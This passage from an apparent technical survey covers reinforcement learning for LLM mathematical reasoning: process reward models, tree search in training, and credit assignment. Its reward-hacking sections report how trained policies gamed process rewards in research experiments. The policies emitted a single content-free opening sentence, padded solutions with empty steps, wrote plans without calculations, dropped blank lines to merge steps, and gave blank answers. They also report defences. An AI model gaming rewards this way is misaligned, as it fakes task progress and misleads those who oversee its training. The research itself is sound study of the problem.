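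The distillation ratio is a lot like PRIME's reward, which is also a per-token log-ratio between two models. But PRIME's reward model learns from the outcomes of the policy's current attempts, so its ratio reflects which tokens tend to go with right answers. The distillation ratio instead reflects what the teacher would have written, and it can be computed without checking the answer.

It is also quite different from judging a step. If a teacher nearly always finds the perimeter as 2 × (3 + 6), a student that writes 3 + 6 + 3 + 6 loses reward for a correct line. If the teacher tends to multiply the sides, as in attempt B, the student earns reward for copying the mistake. The student's steps will probably be about as sound as the teacher's, and the specialists learn by imitation and then by reinforcement learning in their own field. So for reasoning problems, the dense signal in the last stage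 passes on what the teachers learned largely from outcomes.

Some developers work differently. Interconnects describes Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 as closer to R1, in that Microsoft merges specialist models by training on their written traces and then runs another round of reinforcement learning. The published recipe for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 doesn't mention the new method. Zhipu trains GLM-5 with reinforcement learning for reasoning, then agent tasks, then general use, with distillation between the stages. The developers of the leading closed models publish less detail about their recipes, so it is not publicly known how far they reward individual steps.

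## Reward hacking of process reward models: the Berkeley tests

DeepSeek gave reward hacking as one reason for abandoning PRMs but published no example of a policy doing it. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, measured how easily it happens. They tested three PRMs that anyone can download: two from the Skywork series, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the 7-billion-parameter PRM that the Qwen team released in 2025, one of the best error-finders on ProcessBench.

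Skywork's PRMs estimate the chance of success, so Tiwari and colleagues used the last step's score as the score for the whole solution. Qwen's PRM is designed to find the first wrong step, so they used the lowest step score instead.

### Edits that keep or break the logic

The first tests involved no training. The team used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help edit solutions from ProcessBench in eight ways, then compared the two larger PRMs' scores before and after the edits. A good PRM's score should stay the same when only the wording changes and fall when an edit breaks the logic.

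| Edit | Mean change, Qwen | Mean change, Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase a step | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make it wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make it terser | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Plant an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

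In the fence problem, changing the numbers would mean asking about a 5 by 8 metre field while attempt A still computes 2 × (3 + 6).

Changes of wording had little effect on either PRM's scores, which is the correct behavior. Planted assumptions also had little effect on Skywork's scores. Qwen's PRM gave lower scores to most of the solutions with planted assumptions, but a substantial share kept their high scores. The results for swapped questions are unclear because the paper's main text is hard to reconcile with the averages in its table. According to the text, Skywork's scores typically fell by about 0.8 and Qwen's hardly moved.

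Tiwari and colleagues conclude that PRMs detect fluent text rather than verify reasoning. The averages support this better for Skywork's PRM than for Qwen's, which reacted strongly to two of the four damaging edits. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) offers a partial explanation for the errors that PRMs miss. Correct labels outnumber incorrect ones in training data such as PRM800K, so a PRM trained on such data tends to judge steps correct.

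The team also searched for text that would inflate the scores of flawed solutions when added to them. This worked very well against the smallest PRM and poorly or not at all against the other two.

### Training on PRM scores alone

Tiwari and colleagues also tested what happens when a policy trains on these scores. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general model, with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, using the PRM's score as the only reward. They checked final answers to track accuracy but did not reward correct ones.

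With the smaller Skywork PRM, the policy learned to write elaborate mathematics that was nearly always wrong. The reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3–4%, or about one of the competition's 30 problems.

With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 updates and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy now answered every problem with only one sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step". The sentence contains no mistake, so its lowest step score is perfect.

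GRPO can lock in such a habit quickly. Suppose three attempts at a hard problem contain real but faulty work and score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, while a fourth consists only of the opening sentence and scores 1.0. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation 0.35, so the empty attempt gets an advantage of +1.70 and the other three get negative ones. Once the policy writes the same sentence every time, the advantages are all zero and give no signal to undo the habit. An outcome reward would have given all four attempts 0, which provides no learning signal but doesn't favour the empty attempt.

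### How much of the gain was style

In the Skywork run, the policy may have learned better mathematics that still fell short of correct answers, or only a writing style that the PRM scores highly. To find out which, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems, which were not in its training data, without changing the mathematics. If the higher scores came from the mathematics, they should remain after the rephrasing.

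| Solutions | Mean Skywork score |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| Policy after training, rephrased | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.395, and rephrasing took away 0.169 of that:

$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%$$

Tiwari and colleagues attribute this 43% to style and the other 57% to content. "Content" here means whatever survives a change of wording, whether or not it is correct. Most of it was probably incorrect, since accuracy on the training problems was near zero.

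The 43% is also a rough figure. The team reports no scores for rephrased solutions from the untrained policy, so it is unknown how much rephrasing alone lowers this PRM's scores. In the earlier tests, rephrasing lowered the larger Skywork PRM's scores by only 0.02 on average, which suggests that most of the 0.169 drop reflects something the policy learned in training. The contrast also shows that tests on ordinary text can be falsely reassuring, because a PRM whose scores barely change with style on typical solutions may still have stylistic weaknesses that a policy finds after thousands of attempts.

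### A small policy and very hard problems

These runs were close to a worst case. The policy had 1.5 billion parameters and could solve almost none of the problems, so the PRM had hardly any correct solutions to reward. PRMs are also least reliable on hard problems. *VeriGate* finds that the Qwen PRM's scores match answer correctness reasonably well on MATH problems but poorly on harder collections, where many correct solutions get low scores. The runs also had no outcome reward to counteract the PRM's mistakes.

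The runs therefore show that these PRMs are unsafe as the only reward in such conditions, but PRM scores may still be useful in training. Accuracy rose in VeriGate's experiments, which used the same small policy and the same Qwen PRM, but with easier problems and a check of the final answer.

### Limiting what extra steps can earn

Researchers had been looking for defences since at least 2024, when Gao, Xu and colleagues documented a different kind of hacking in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO, using the sum of all step scores plus a reward for a correct answer. When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, the model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" (score 0.98) and "Find known numbers" (0.97), then added many more that did nothing to solve the problem. As training continued, some steps shrank to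 a single word or an emoji.

The answer check could not prevent this because the sum of the step rewards had no upper limit. In the experiments, a right answer earned 5 points and each step earned up to 1, so six empty steps scored at 0.98 each earned more than a right answer.

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs. *Clip* subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each step's score $r_k$ and cuts off anything above zero:

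$$r_k^{\text{clip}} = \min(r_k - \eta,\; 0)$$

With $\eta = 0.7$, a step scoring 0.98 gets a reward of 0, and one scoring 0.2 gets $-0.5$. The policy can no longer increase its reward by adding unnecessary steps, only by avoiding bad ones.

*Delta* rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's, $r_k - r_{k+1}$. The last step gets nothing, since the answer check covers it, and the second-to-last step keeps its full score. For example, four steps scoring 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 earn 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0. The rewards add up to the first step's score, 0.9, however many steps follow. The rewards from any later step onwards also add up to that step's score, except at the last step.

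| Reward | Accuracy on MATH (%) |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.90 |
| Right answer only | 30.58 |
| With raw step scores, after 1 epoch | 11.16 |
| With normalised step scores, after 2 epochs | 29.66 |
| With normalised step scores, after 5 epochs | 12.36 |
| With Clip | 30.30 |
| With Delta | 30.68 |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.44 |

Normalising the scores, as in the step-level version of GRPO from the DeepSeekMath paper, only delayed the collapse. Clip and Delta prevented it, but even with both, training with the PRM beat training with the outcome reward alone by less than one percentage point.

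### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the sum itself. Their method, PURE, credits a step with the lowest score still to come. If $w$ is the worst step in a solution of $n$ steps, the credit for step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

If three steps score 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, adding each step's score to the scores after it gives them credits of 1.9, 1.0 and 0.9, so the bad middle step gets more credit than the good step after it. PURE gives them credits of 0.1, 0.1 and 0. In practice, it uses a smooth approximation that multiplies each score by a weight close to 1 for the worst step and close to 0 for the others.

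Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems. Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at update 25 when the step scores were summed. With the worst step's score instead and no outcome reward, the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 39.5% to 49.3%, compared with 48.3% from outcome rewards alone. Runs that used the PRM needed about 30% as many updates as outcome-only runs to reach the same accuracy on MATH.

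But the run with worst-step scores and no outcome reward also failed, at update 270. Its answers became irrelevant remarks such as "Thank you" and "Happy Birthday", or were empty. A PRM of this kind scores each step without access to what follows, so its score can't reflect that the solution ends there. Every PURE run that relied on the PRM alone eventually failed this way. The 49.3% comes from the best saved version of the policy, which developers could identify only by checking answers.

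Cheng and colleagues describe two other forms of hacking. With summed scores, the policy wrote plans but never carried them out. One response to a trigonometry problem has seven headed steps, from rewriting the expression to combining the results, but no calculations. The second form appeared when the baseline in the advantage penalised solutions with more steps. The PRM's software starts a new step at each blank line, so the policy stopped writing blank lines, which made the whole solution count as one step.

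The Berkeley run with the Qwen PRM is further evidence that the worst-step rule is not enough. Tiwari and colleagues also used the lowest step score, though they assigned it to the whole attempt, and their policy collapsed within 100 updates. Taking the minimum removes the reward for padding but favours saying as little as possible.

### A PRM trained without labels

The choice of PRM also affects how soon hacking begins. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, trained one with neither human marks nor known answers. They showed solutions to a general model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and read off the probability it gave to a plus or a minus sign after each step. If $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are these probabilities, the score for the claim that step $j$ is the first wrong one is

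$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+$$

Suppose the model gives B's first step on the fence problem a 0.7 chance of a minus and the second step a 0.9 chance of a plus. "The first error is in step 1" then scores log 0.7 = −0.36, which is higher than the score for "there is no error", log 0.3 + log 0.9 = −1.31. Gadetsky and colleagues scored about 13 solutions together because language models judge more reliably when they see several cases at once. They trained the PRM to choose error positions with high joint scores.

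For comparison, the researchers trained a second PRM on the same solutions, using the human labels from PRM800K. They then trained three policies with each PRM as the only reward, applying PURE's worst-step rule and running each combination of PRM and policy three times.

| Policy | Hacking with human-label PRM | Hacking with unsupervised PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | around update 30 | around update 100 |
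| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | before update 50 | none in 532 updates |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | after several hundred updates | none in 532 updates |

The failures also differed. Policies trained on the human-label PRM eventually returned blank or nearly blank answers. With the unsupervised PRM, Qwen2.5-7B wrote one correct opening step and stopped. Asked for the sum of the values of $n$ that satisfy |2n − 7| = 3, it stated only that 2n − 7 must be 3 or −3 and scored 0.99. The PRM measures only whether each step is correct, so a trace like this can score highly without solving the problem.

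Gadetsky and colleagues tested where the difference came from by having the unsupervised PRM label the solutions and training a third PRM on those labels with the ordinary supervised method. The blank answers did not return, but the policy still hacked the reward by writing its full solution as a single step. The type of hacking therefore seems to depend more on the labels than on the training method. It is still unknown why these labels prevent blank answers.

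Greater accuracy does not explain why some PRMs hold up better than others. The unsupervised PRM averages about 48 on ProcessBench, while Cheng and colleagues' PRM, trained on human labels, scores 57.5, and Qwen's released PRM, which collapsed in the Berkeley test, scores 73.5. There is no reason for ProcessBench to include empty solutions, so a high score there is weak evidence of how a PRM will hold up in training.

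### Bringing the final answer back in

Cheng and colleagues' main remedy was to add outcome rewards for a random tenth of the problems. Training then remained stable, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached their best average across five benchmarks, 53.3%. Nearly all of its lead over outcome rewards alone comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5% against 60.0%. Across the other four, it averaged 46.0% against 45.3%. The two other policies gained 3.8 and 2.7 points across all five benchmarks.

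Gadetsky and colleagues repeated the recipe and got a worse result. With their human-label PRM, all three policies hacked the reward despite the outcome rewards, and in one run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B the hacking began earlier than without them. A likely reason is that too few problems, only a tenth, had outcome rewards. Their PRM scored blank answers at about 0.65, so on the other nine-tenths a blank answer still earned more than any real attempt whose worst step scored lower than that. They suggest that a larger share of outcome rewards, or different weights, might help.

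An answer check does not fully prevent reward hacking either. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in a run with Qwen2.5-7B, the policy began to produce long, repetitive texts that passed the check, and training collapsed within five updates.

A larger share of outcome reward did work in one study that used the same small Skywork PRM as the Berkeley team. In *Step-GRPO* (AAAI 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues combined rewards for format, correct answers and PRM scores in the ratio 1:4:3. They also replaced the minimum step score, which they think a harmless detour can lower, with a weighted average that favours early steps and penalises length. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model improved from 28.7% to 36.7% on AIME 2024, a gain of two or three problems. They also report better reasoning steps, but they measure this by PRM score, which the Berkeley tests show can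 rise without any improvement in the mathematics.

When some attempts in a group are right and others wrong, VeriGate uses only the outcome reward. When all of them fail, it uses the PRM, because GRPO would otherwise learn nothing from the group. At the start of training, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy failed every attempt on 45.6% of MATH problems. VeriGate reports average accuracy gains of about 20% for that policy and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one, along with less reward hacking. It also proves that its advantages do not change if a trick uniformly raises or scales all the summed step scores in a group. The proof does not cover tricks that appear in only some of the attempts, and because VeriGate adds up future step scores, a padded attempt could still score higher than the others when every attempt fails.

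Multiplying the process and outcome rewards is simpler. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends it because a wrong answer can still earn a reward when the two are added, but their product is zero. *PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested both the process reward alone and the product. Its process reward came from a general model that compared each solution with a reference and gave the whole solution a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Used alone, this reward led Qwen2.5-7B to write longer and longer answers. As the reward approached its maximum, accuracy on OlympiadBench fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 updates. The product avoided the collapse but peaked at 46.7%, hardly better than the 46.3% from outcome rewards alone.

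Tan and colleagues did better by computing two advantages and adding them. One compares outcomes across the whole group, and the other compares process scores among the right answers only. On the fence problem, suppose the judge gives attempt A a 1 and attempt B, which confuses area with perimeter, a 0. Both have an outcome advantage of +1. Their process advantages are +1 and −1, so A ends with +2 and B with 0, while C and D stay at −1. The process score can't raise a wrong answer's advantage, and a right answer with bad reasoning no longer gets as large an advantage as one with sound reasoning.

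This raised the peak on OlympiadBench to 51.3%, and across five models and six benchmarks it beat outcome rewards in 28 of 30 comparisons. The method works as intended only if the judge detects B's mistake, and every token in an attempt still receives the same credit. All six benchmarks check only the result, so it is not known whether solutions like B became rarer.

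## Planning by tree search during training: DeepSearch

A policy can exploit a trained PRM. Step scores can instead come from a tree of attempts that branch off from one another partway through, with a program checking the final answers. The best-known way to grow such a tree is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which DeepMind's AlphaGo used to play Go. DeepSearch, which researchers at Stanford, the University of Tokyo and other institutions published in September 2025, runs MCTS during training.

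### The four moves of the search

Here is a small tree for the fence problem, with numbered steps:

```
0  the question
├─ 1  2 × (3 + 6) = 18
│   ├─ 3  18 × 2 = 36   (right)
│   └─ 4  18 × 2 = 38   (wrong)
└─ 2  3 + 6 = 9
```

MCTS builds it by repeating four moves:

1. *Select*: start at the question and follow the most promising branch to a step that still has untried continuations.
2. *Expand*: have the policy write a new next step there.
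3. *Simulate*: have the policy finish the solution, and check the answer.
4. *Pass the value back*: add the result, 1 or 0, to the record of every step on the path. A step's value is the average of the results that have passed through it.

The values change as follows over four rounds:

| Round | Path | Result | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 → 1, then finished | 1 | 1 | 1 | | | |
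| 2 | 0 → 2, then finished | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | | |
| 3 | 0 → 1 → 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| 4 | 0 → 1 → 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

To decide which branch is most promising, MCTS usually applies a rule called UCT. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, give it in roughly this form, where $Q$ is a branch's value, $N$ is the number of visits to it, $N_{\text{parent}}$ is the number of visits to the step before it, and $c$ is a constant:

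$$Q + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(N_{\text{parent}}+1)}{N}}$$

The first term favours branches that have done well, and the second favours branches the search has rarely tried. With $c = 1$, step 1 scores 1.40 after the fourth round and step 2 scores 1.27, so the search continues below step 1. One more failure below step 1 would change the scores to 1.17 and 1.34, and the search would turn to step 2.

These values estimate the chance of success, as labels from repeated completion do, so attempt B's wrong first step would get as high a value as step 1.

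### Early uses, and DeepSeek's failed attempt

At first, researchers mostly used tree search to prepare training data, as in ReST-MCTS* (2024) and rStar-Math (January 2025). Both methods searched for solutions to problems with known answers, trained the policy on good ones, and used the search results for each step to train a step scorer. The scorer then guided the next round of search.

DeepSeek tried a similar loop early in the development of R1. It prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps with tags, and a pre-trained value model guided the search. DeepSeek then trained the policy and the value model on the solutions the search found, and repeated the process.

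*DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons why this did not scale. First, the space of possible texts is exponentially larger than the space of chess positions. DeepSeek therefore limited how far the search could extend each node, but this could leave the model stuck in a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves. Second, the value model guides every step of the search, so its mistakes directly lower the quality of the solutions, and a value model that can judge small steps is hard to train. AlphaGo succeeded because its value model kept improving, but DeepSeek could not reproduce this with text. It concluded that MCTS can help at test time if there is already a good value model, but that using search to make a model repeatedly improve itself remains a major challenge. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, likewise identifies the computation required and the quality of the rewards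 as the two main bottlenecks.

### How DeepSearch chooses what to explore

*DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses no value model and derives all its step values from checking final answers. Training started from Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B v2, an NVIDIA model with 1.5 billion parameters that had already received 3,000 reinforcement learning updates.

In DeepSearch, a "step" is a block of 256 tokens, so a boundary can fall in the middle of an equation. The policy writes eight candidates for each next block, and a path can be up to 64 blocks long. A full tree would have $8^{64}$ endings, or about $6 \times 10^{57}$, so the search can cover only a tiny fraction of it and must choose carefully which branches to explore.

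DeepSearch uses UCT to choose among the eight candidates. To decide where to continue next, it does not start again from the question. It compares every unexpanded node in the tree using the score

$$F(s) = \lambda_1 \tanh\big(Q_{\text{parent}}(s)\big) + \lambda_2 H(s) + \lambda_3 \sqrt{d(s)/64}$$

where $Q_{\text{parent}}$ is the average value of the preceding step, $H$ measures how uncertain the policy was when writing the block, and $d$ is the node's depth. The function $\tanh$ squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The final version sets $\lambda_1 = 0.4$ and $\lambda_3 = 0.01$ and leaves out the uncertainty term, so depth does little more than break ties.

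Wu and colleagues tested this rule on 1,200 samples from very hard problems. It averaged 189 rounds per tree, compared with 210 for ordinary UCT, and the average reward of a path rose from −0.82 to −0.65. A correct path counts as +1 and any other as −1, so the share of successful paths roughly doubled, from 9% to 18%. Each tree still took about 18 minutes, nearly all of it spent generating text.

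### How a step gets its credit

In each round, the search passes back the result of only one path. It uses a path with a correct answer if it has found one, and otherwise the wrong path on which the policy was most confident. Wu and colleagues reason that confident mistakes reveal systematic errors. Choosing a wrong path at random instead lowered the final average accuracy by 0.86 percentage points.

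The result is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong or unfinished one. Step $i$ on a path of $l$ steps receives the result multiplied by $\max(i/l,\ 0.1)$, so later steps get more of the credit or blame. How this changes the step's value $q$ depends on its history:

- If the step has no value yet, or its value has the same sign as the result, DeepSearch adds the new amount.
- If the step has only led to failures and now leads to a success, the new amount replaces the old value.
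- If the step has ever led to a success, failures no longer lower its value.

The rationale for this asymmetry is that one success shows a step can lead to the right answer, while a later failure may be caused by a different step.

To turn values into advantages, DeepSearch applies $\tanh$ to the values of intermediate steps and subtracts $\mu$, the average result over all endings in the tree:

$$\hat A_j = \tanh(q_j) - \mu$$

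Every token in the block gets this advantage. Training then uses the same kind of capped update as DAPO, a popular refinement of GRPO.

Suppose a search finds the four attempts at the fence problem in four separate rounds. Two endings are right and two are wrong, so $\mu = 0$.

| Step | Value | Advantage in DeepSearch | Advantage with outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C: 2 × (3 + 6) = 18 | +0.5 | +0.46 | +1 in A, −1 in C |
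| B: 3 × 6 = 18 | +0.5 | +0.46 | +1 |
| D: 3 + 6 = 9 | −0.5 | −0.46 | −1 |
| Last step of A and of B | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Last step of C and of D | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The tree fixes one of the problems with outcome rewards. C's first step is the same node as A's, so it is no longer penalized for C's multiplication error. But the step where B confuses area with perimeter is rewarded exactly as much as the correct step, and because it has led to a right answer once, later failures can't make its value negative. D's last step, a correct multiplication, still gets −1.

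Taken literally, the formula can also encourage steps that have led only to wrong answers when a problem is hard. If seven of a tree's eight endings are wrong, $\mu$ is −0.75. A first step that has led only to a wrong answer, with a value of −0.46 after $\tanh$, then gets an advantage of +0.29. This happens because the formula shrinks the values of early steps but not the average it subtracts from them.

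### Saving searches for unsolved problems

Searching on every problem would take too much compute, so the policy first makes four ordinary attempts at each problem in DeepMath-103K, a large collection of hard mathematics problems. DeepSearch keeps only the problems with a success rate below 25%, meaning all four attempts failed. Such failures provide no training signal for GRPO.

If the search finds a correct solution but the policy still cannot solve the problem reliably after training, DeepSearch stores the solution. The next time the problem appears, DeepSearch trains the policy on the stored solution and new ordinary attempts, without searching again. The first round began with 13,658 unsolved problems. By the fifth round, 2,894 of the remaining problems had a stored solution and 5,829 had none.

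### DeepSearch against longer training

Wu and colleagues also continued training the same starting model using DAPO without search. Accuracy is the average over six mathematics benchmarks, with 32 attempts per problem.

| Further training | Updates | GPU-hours | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | | 61.70 |
| DAPO | 325 | 326 | 61.78 |
| DAPO with a penalty for drift | 785 | 789 | 62.08 |
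| DAPO with a penalty for drift | 1,875 | 1,883 | 62.02 |
| DeepSearch | 50 | 330 | 62.95 |

With the same amount of computing, DeepSearch finished 1.17 points ahead of training without search. Each of its updates took more than six times as much computing, but 50 of them produced a better result than 1,875 updates without search. The gain is small in absolute terms. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 51.77% to 53.65%, or about half a problem, and the results have no error ranges.

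The paper also makes two larger claims about efficiency. The first is that DeepSearch used 5.7 times fewer GPU-hours than longer training, but this compares it with the 1,883-hour run, which did no better than the 789-hour one. The second is a 72-fold improvement over the 24,000 GPU-hours used to train the starting model. DeepSearch started from that model, so its 330 hours come on top of the 24,000.

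The first version of DeepSearch, which used a simpler rule for passing values back, scored 60.27%, below the starting model, so adding search alone did not help. The new rule raised the score to 61.38% when every step still received the credit of its final answer. Giving each step its own value raised it to 61.85%, about the same as DAPO with equal compute. Changes to the normalisation added 0.47 points, and comparing nodes across the whole tree added the last 0.63. None of these variants removed the filter for hard problems or the stored solutions, so the contribution of those two components is unknown.

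These scores measure only whether final answers are correct. The evidence about the reasoning is six selected examples, in which DeepSearch's traces are shorter and more orderly. In one, the starting model keeps repeating "Wait 5 + 3 is 8?" before giving a wrong answer. The examples suggest that training reduced such looping, but they do not show how often the steps are sound.

### Which of DeepSeek's objections remain

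DeepSearch avoids the objection about the value model by not using one. This works only if the search finds some correct answers, and after four rounds of training the search had still found none for two-thirds of the remaining problems.

DeepSearch only partly answers the objection about the size of the search space. Blocks of 256 tokens make the tree much smaller than a tree of single tokens, and comparing nodes across the whole tree can move the search away from a dead end. But allowing only eight candidates per step still restricts exploration, and this is the sort of restriction that DeepSeek said could trap the model in a local optimum. Much of the reduction in the search space also comes from a strong starting policy, which makes most possible texts too unlikely to come up.

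DeepSearch does not show that a model can keep improving through its own searches, which was DeepSeek's broader goal. It added 50 updates to a small model that had already been trained for a long time, and Wu and colleagues did not test it at the scale of R1.

### Trees in 2026, at equal compute

Much of the later work drops the full four-move search. Methods such as TreeRPO and TreeRL, both from 2025, let the policy's attempts fork at chosen points and compare the branches. This can save computation because branches share a beginning. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) notes that the text up to a fork needs to be generated only once. Two methods that make the same number of attempts may therefore use different amounts of computation.

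*Maximizing Rollout Informativeness under a Fixed Budget* (2026) reports time as well, for models that can use tools. Its tree method took 65.5 seconds per update, against 57.3 for ordinary GRPO, but needed 138 updates to score 28% on AIME 2025, where GRPO needed 248. That works out to about 2.5 hours against 3.9. (The same table lists GRPO's accuracy as 27.7%, just below the target it is supposed to have reached.)

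Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the clearest comparison at equal compute in *BRIAR*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, and averaged accuracy over five benchmarks and three training runs.

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| DAPO | 43.7 |
| DAPO, with GPU-hours per update matched | 45.1 |
| TreeRPO | 45.3 |
| TreeRL | 46.0 |
| BRIAR | 48.1 |

TreeRL beats standard DAPO by 2.3 points, but the lead falls to 0.9 when DAPO gets the same compute. TreeRPO's lead falls from 1.6 points to 0.2, while BRIAR, the new method, still leads by 3.0. Tree methods therefore keep an advantage at equal compute, but it is small for the older methods, and the largest figure comes from BRIAR's own developers.

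Zhang and colleagues also found that training with standard MCTS added little. When answering by ordinary sampling, models trained with it beat models trained with DAPO by 0.7 points (Qwen2.5-7B) and 1.3 points (Qwen3-4B).

They attribute part of the problem to the visit counts in the UCT formula. The search treats two wordings of the same idea as different branches, so "add up the sides" and "sum the four edges" each get their own bonus for being new. In a simplified setting, they prove that if every bad idea comes in $m$ equivalent wordings, the search loses $m$ times as much to exploration in the long run as it would with shared counts.

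Their remedy uses the network's internal activity to estimate how familiar an idea is. Each time the system sees a state, it assigns fresh random labels of +1 or −1, and a small added layer learns to predict them. The best prediction is the average of the labels seen. For a state seen $n$ times, the square of that average is about $1/n$, so it works as an inverse count, and similar states share a count. Training with these counts raised ordinary-sampling accuracy by a further 1.9 and 0.7 points over standard MCTS.

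### Where to fork, and whether the credit is right

BRIAR starts from a limit on how much credit there is to find. Let $V$ be the policy's chance of success at the start and $A_d$ the change in that chance at step $d$. Over all the ways the policy might continue,

$$\sum_d \mathbb{E}\big[A_d^2\big] = V(1-V) \le \tfrac14$$

This holds because the chance of success always ends at 0 or 1 and its average change at each step is zero. The same limit applies from any later point in a solution, so once success or failure is nearly certain, the remaining steps can carry almost no credit, and forking there wastes samples.

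Many methods fork where the policy is unsure of its next words, but this uncertainty is often only about phrasing. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) proposes forking just before the step that most changes the model's prediction of the final answer. To find that step, the method interrupts the trace at line breaks with "So the final answer is" and measures how the probabilities of the first answer token change. In one AIME solution, the usual uncertainty rule placed six of its ten forks after success was already assured. When used to train OLMo-3-7B on mathematics, the new rule reached 23.3% accuracy, compared with 20.7% for the uncertainty rule and 19.5% for forking halfway. On Qwen3-4B, it tied with the uncertainty rule at 28.7%. The study compares tree-based methods only with each other.

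The values in a tree are also estimated from few samples. Zhang's survey of credit assignment treats the credit scores from trained critics, judges and process reward models as proxies unless they are calibrated, for instance against real continuations. Yang and colleagues checked the values in 128 trees this way, sampling 256 continuations from every node. Averaging over a node's branches, as TreeRPO does, gave the wrong sign to 24.8% of the steps that made a real difference, so training would have discouraged helpful steps or encouraged harmful ones. BRIAR estimates all the values in a tree together and gives less weight to an apparent change when few attempts support it or when the outcome was already nearly settled. This cut the share of wrong signs to 8.9%.

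Yang and colleagues also used a language model to search reasoning traces on AIME 2024 for critical errors. The error rate was 34.8% after DAPO, 30.5% after TreeRL and 25.9% after BRIAR. The share of successful corrections rose from 4.9% with DAPO to 20.1% with BRIAR. These are some of the few measurements of reasoning steps in this line of work, and they are encouraging. But BRIAR also solves more of the problems, and a model that reaches more right answers will usually make fewer critical errors. Counting errors only in solutions with right answers, as DeepMind did in 2022, would show whether solutions like attempt B became rarer.

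## Rewarding the planning parts of a solution: HICRA

Without tree search, a change of approach appears only in the wording of a trace, for example "let's try a different approach". *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs Through Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) proposed giving such words extra credit, using a method called Hierarchy-Aware Credit Assignment (HICRA). HICRA needs no process reward model or extra completions. It uses only the reward from the final result and changes how much of the resulting credit each token gets.

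### Finding the planning phrases

Wang and colleagues distinguish planning tokens from *execution tokens*, which make up the rest of the trace and include calculations and substitutions. The same word can be either kind, depending on its context, so the team looks for whole phrases, which they call *strategic grams*. These make three kinds of move:

| Move | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deduction | "we can use the fact that", "this implies that" |
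| Branching | "let's try a different approach", "consider the case where" |
| Backtracking | "but the problem mentions that", "let's go back a step" |

An automatic procedure finds the phrases in a large collection of successful solutions:

1. Extract every run of three to five words and group the runs by meaning, using a small language model that turns each one into a list of numbers. "Let's try a different angle" and "let's explore a different possibility" should end up in the same cluster.
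2. For each cluster, count the solutions that contain at least one of its phrases.
3. Keep the 20% of clusters that occur in the most solutions. Every token in one of their phrases counts as a planning token.

Planning phrases are meant to be reusable scaffolding that appears in many solutions but only a few times in each. The procedure checks only whether a phrase appears in many solutions, and ordinary connecting words easily do. The published list includes "so", "but", "since" and "now", even though the procedure is supposed to collect phrases of three to five words. Wang and colleagues give "so we add 5 to both sides" as an example of execution, yet "so" is on their list of planning phrases.

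The frequency filter also tends to leave out the content of a plan. In the fence problem, the decisive idea is that the fence runs along the perimeter. But "perimeter" is rare in solutions about probability or number theory, so it would probably count as an execution token. A stock phrase such as "the key insight is" can show where a plan begins, but the plan itself, if there is one, is in the words that follow.

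### The two phases of training

Wang and colleagues used the phrases to follow reinforcement learning in eight models, some of which also take images. They relied on three measures:

- *Perplexity* is low when the model finds a text predictable. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and at 0.8 it is 1.25. The team divided each value by its value at the start of training.
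- *Token entropy* measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. It is $-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$, where $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$.
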